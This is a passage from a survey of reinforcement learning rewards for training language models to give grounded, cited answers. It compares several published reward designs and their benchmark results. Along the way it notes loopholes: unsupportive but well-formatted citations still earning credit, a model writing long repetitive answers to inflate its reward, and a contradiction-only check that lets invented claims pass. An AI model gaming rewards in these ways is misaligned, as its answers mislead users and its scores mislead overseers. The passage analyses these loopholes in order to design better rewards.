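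*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) checks each citation with a model that predicts whether one text supports another. A statement that contains the correct answer earns 0.5. A correct citation adds 0.5 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5, so a correct answer with an incorrect citation earns nothing. Badly formatted output gets no credit for answers or citations.

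Training starts with questions that the documents can answer. It then adds questions that the documents cannot answer and rewards the model for refusing them. Sim and colleagues evaluated the models with Trust-Score, which averages scores for correct answers, citations and appropriate refusals. Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for models that do not.

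Some failures do not show up in the averages. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B without reasoning answered only 1–4% of questions before training and all of them afterward, including those that the documents could not answer. The first stage may have caused this, since refusing receives no reward there. If a model has stopped refusing by the second stage, GRPO has no refusals to reward.

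Long reports need a different method because they contain many claims and have no single correct answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) extracts each claim and has a language model rate how well the cited text supports it, with 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it does not need one and 0 if it does. The reward combines these ratings with a measure of precision and the share of citations that point to a real source.

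*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward that weights support for the claims at 0.6 and citation format at 0.4. Because the two scores are added, an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing still earns 0.4. The judge's instructions also describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the source, which could favor copying over explanation.

### Combining citations with correctness

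Another option is to give credit for citations only when the final answer is right. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, do this for search agents that answer difficult questions and explain how they found the answer. A language model first splits the question into separate facts. A fact counts if the agent names the people or things involved, cites pages that support it, and connects it to the final answer through other supported facts. The reward is

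$$R = 0.7\,R_{answer} + 0.3\,R_{answer}\,\hat{R}_{facts}$$

where $R_{answer}$ is 1 or 0 and $\hat{R}_{facts}$ is the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share among the attempts at that question. Suppose the best attempt establishes six of eight facts and another establishes three. If both reach the right answer, they earn 1.00 and 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. To stop the agent from collecting credit by citing a huge number of pages, the judge considers at most 20.

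A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 24.8% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web search questions, compared with 18.9% when trained with a reward based only on the final answer. The model scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, so the answer-only reward made it slightly worse on this test. This reward also beat the answer-only reward on the other three benchmarks. These tests score final answers, which both rewards aimed to improve, so the citation credit seems to have helped the agent search as well as explain.

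A model can answer from memory and add citations afterward, so Tan and colleagues measure how much the answer depends on the documents. They compute the answer's log-probability with all the documents, then again without the supporting document whose removal lowers it most. The reward is the difference divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, and small differences count as zero. For example, if a 25-token answer has a log-probability of −10 with all the documents and −30 without that one, the reward is 20/5, or 4. If the model already knew the answer, removing the document would change the log-probability little, and the reward would be almost zero.

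Without the length correction, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers, but dividing by the full length hindered learning. Tan and colleagues also rescaled the reward within each group of answers, then multiplied it by an accuracy score of 1 or 0. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. PRGB is a test that replaces facts with placeholders, so the model cannot answer from memory.

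| Reward after SFT | Average accuracy, seven test sets | PRGB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Citations | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Accuracy | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Citations and accuracy, summed | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| Dependence on documents | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| Dependence on documents, multiplied by accuracy | 85.0 | 89.4 |

A separate test compared multiplying the two scores with adding them, which bears on SearchLLM's gate:

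| How the method removes documents | Measure | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important document | Question answering | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| Most important document | PRGB | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Average over supporting documents | Question answering | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Average over supporting documents | PRGB | 78.2 | 79.5 |

Multiplication gave the best result for question answering, but addition gave better results in the other three comparisons. One reason may be the rescaling, which gives the least document-dependent answer in each group a score of zero. When the scores are multiplied, that answer gets a reward of zero even if it is correct. SearchLLM's gate does not rescale scores this way, so the two tests are not equivalent, but multiplication is not always better.

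This reward also relies on the documents being correct. If a page gives the wrong date and the model instead gives the right one from its training, the model may lose reward.

### No reward after a single error

The strictest gate gives no credit to an answer with an error. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a reward of 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The model being trained never sees these pages, so the method improves its answers from memory but does not train it to use search results. It is still a useful test of a strict grounding reward.

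The binary reward reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers by 39.3%. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the reduction did not come simply from giving less information. A continuous reward based on the share of correct claims reduced errors less. It also lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the binary reward. Chen and colleagues found that the continuous reward was easier to influence through style and more sensitive to mistakes in retrieval and checking.

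These results depend less on the training reward than SearchLLM's automatic scores do. Qwen3-32B checked for contradictions during training, while GPT-4.1 models extracted the claims in the test answers and checked whether the evidence supported them. The test was also stricter than the reward, because it rejected claims that no page mentions, which a check for contradictions would pass.

Suppose the retrieved pages describe a hotel but do not mention parking. If the reward penalizes only claims that contradict the pages, a model that invents a free car park keeps its full reward. Requiring support for every claim would penalize the invention, but it would also penalize true claims that the retrieved pages do not cover.
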